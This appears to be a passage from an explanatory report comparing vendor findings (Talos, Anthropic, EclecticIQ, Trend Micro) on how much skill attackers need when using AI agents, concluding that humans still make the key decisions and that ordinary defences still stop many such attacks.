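Talos and Anthropic disagree about how much skill attackers need. Anthropic writes that people no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Talos found that people's existing skills largely determined what they achieved with AI. Novices produced software that barely worked, while experts built very effective systems. Talos is the better guide to the ordinary attacker, because Anthropic picked its most striking cases. BOSSAI fits Talos's account well enough. Its operator could set up servers and connect a dozen agents, but couldn't get reliable results from them.

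The two companies agree more closely on what people still do. Anthropic found that attackers generally still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from the results. It also says that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so an attack doesn't have to be autonomous to do great damage. EclecticIQ's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), a July review of reports from Google, Microsoft and other companies, largely agrees with CISA that AI adds speed and scale more than new methods. It also says that attackers now need fewer skilled people.

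Ordinary defences can still stop these attacks. In some of the Latin American attacks, Trend Micro saw the agent get into one system but no further into the network, because the victim had configured the rest securely.
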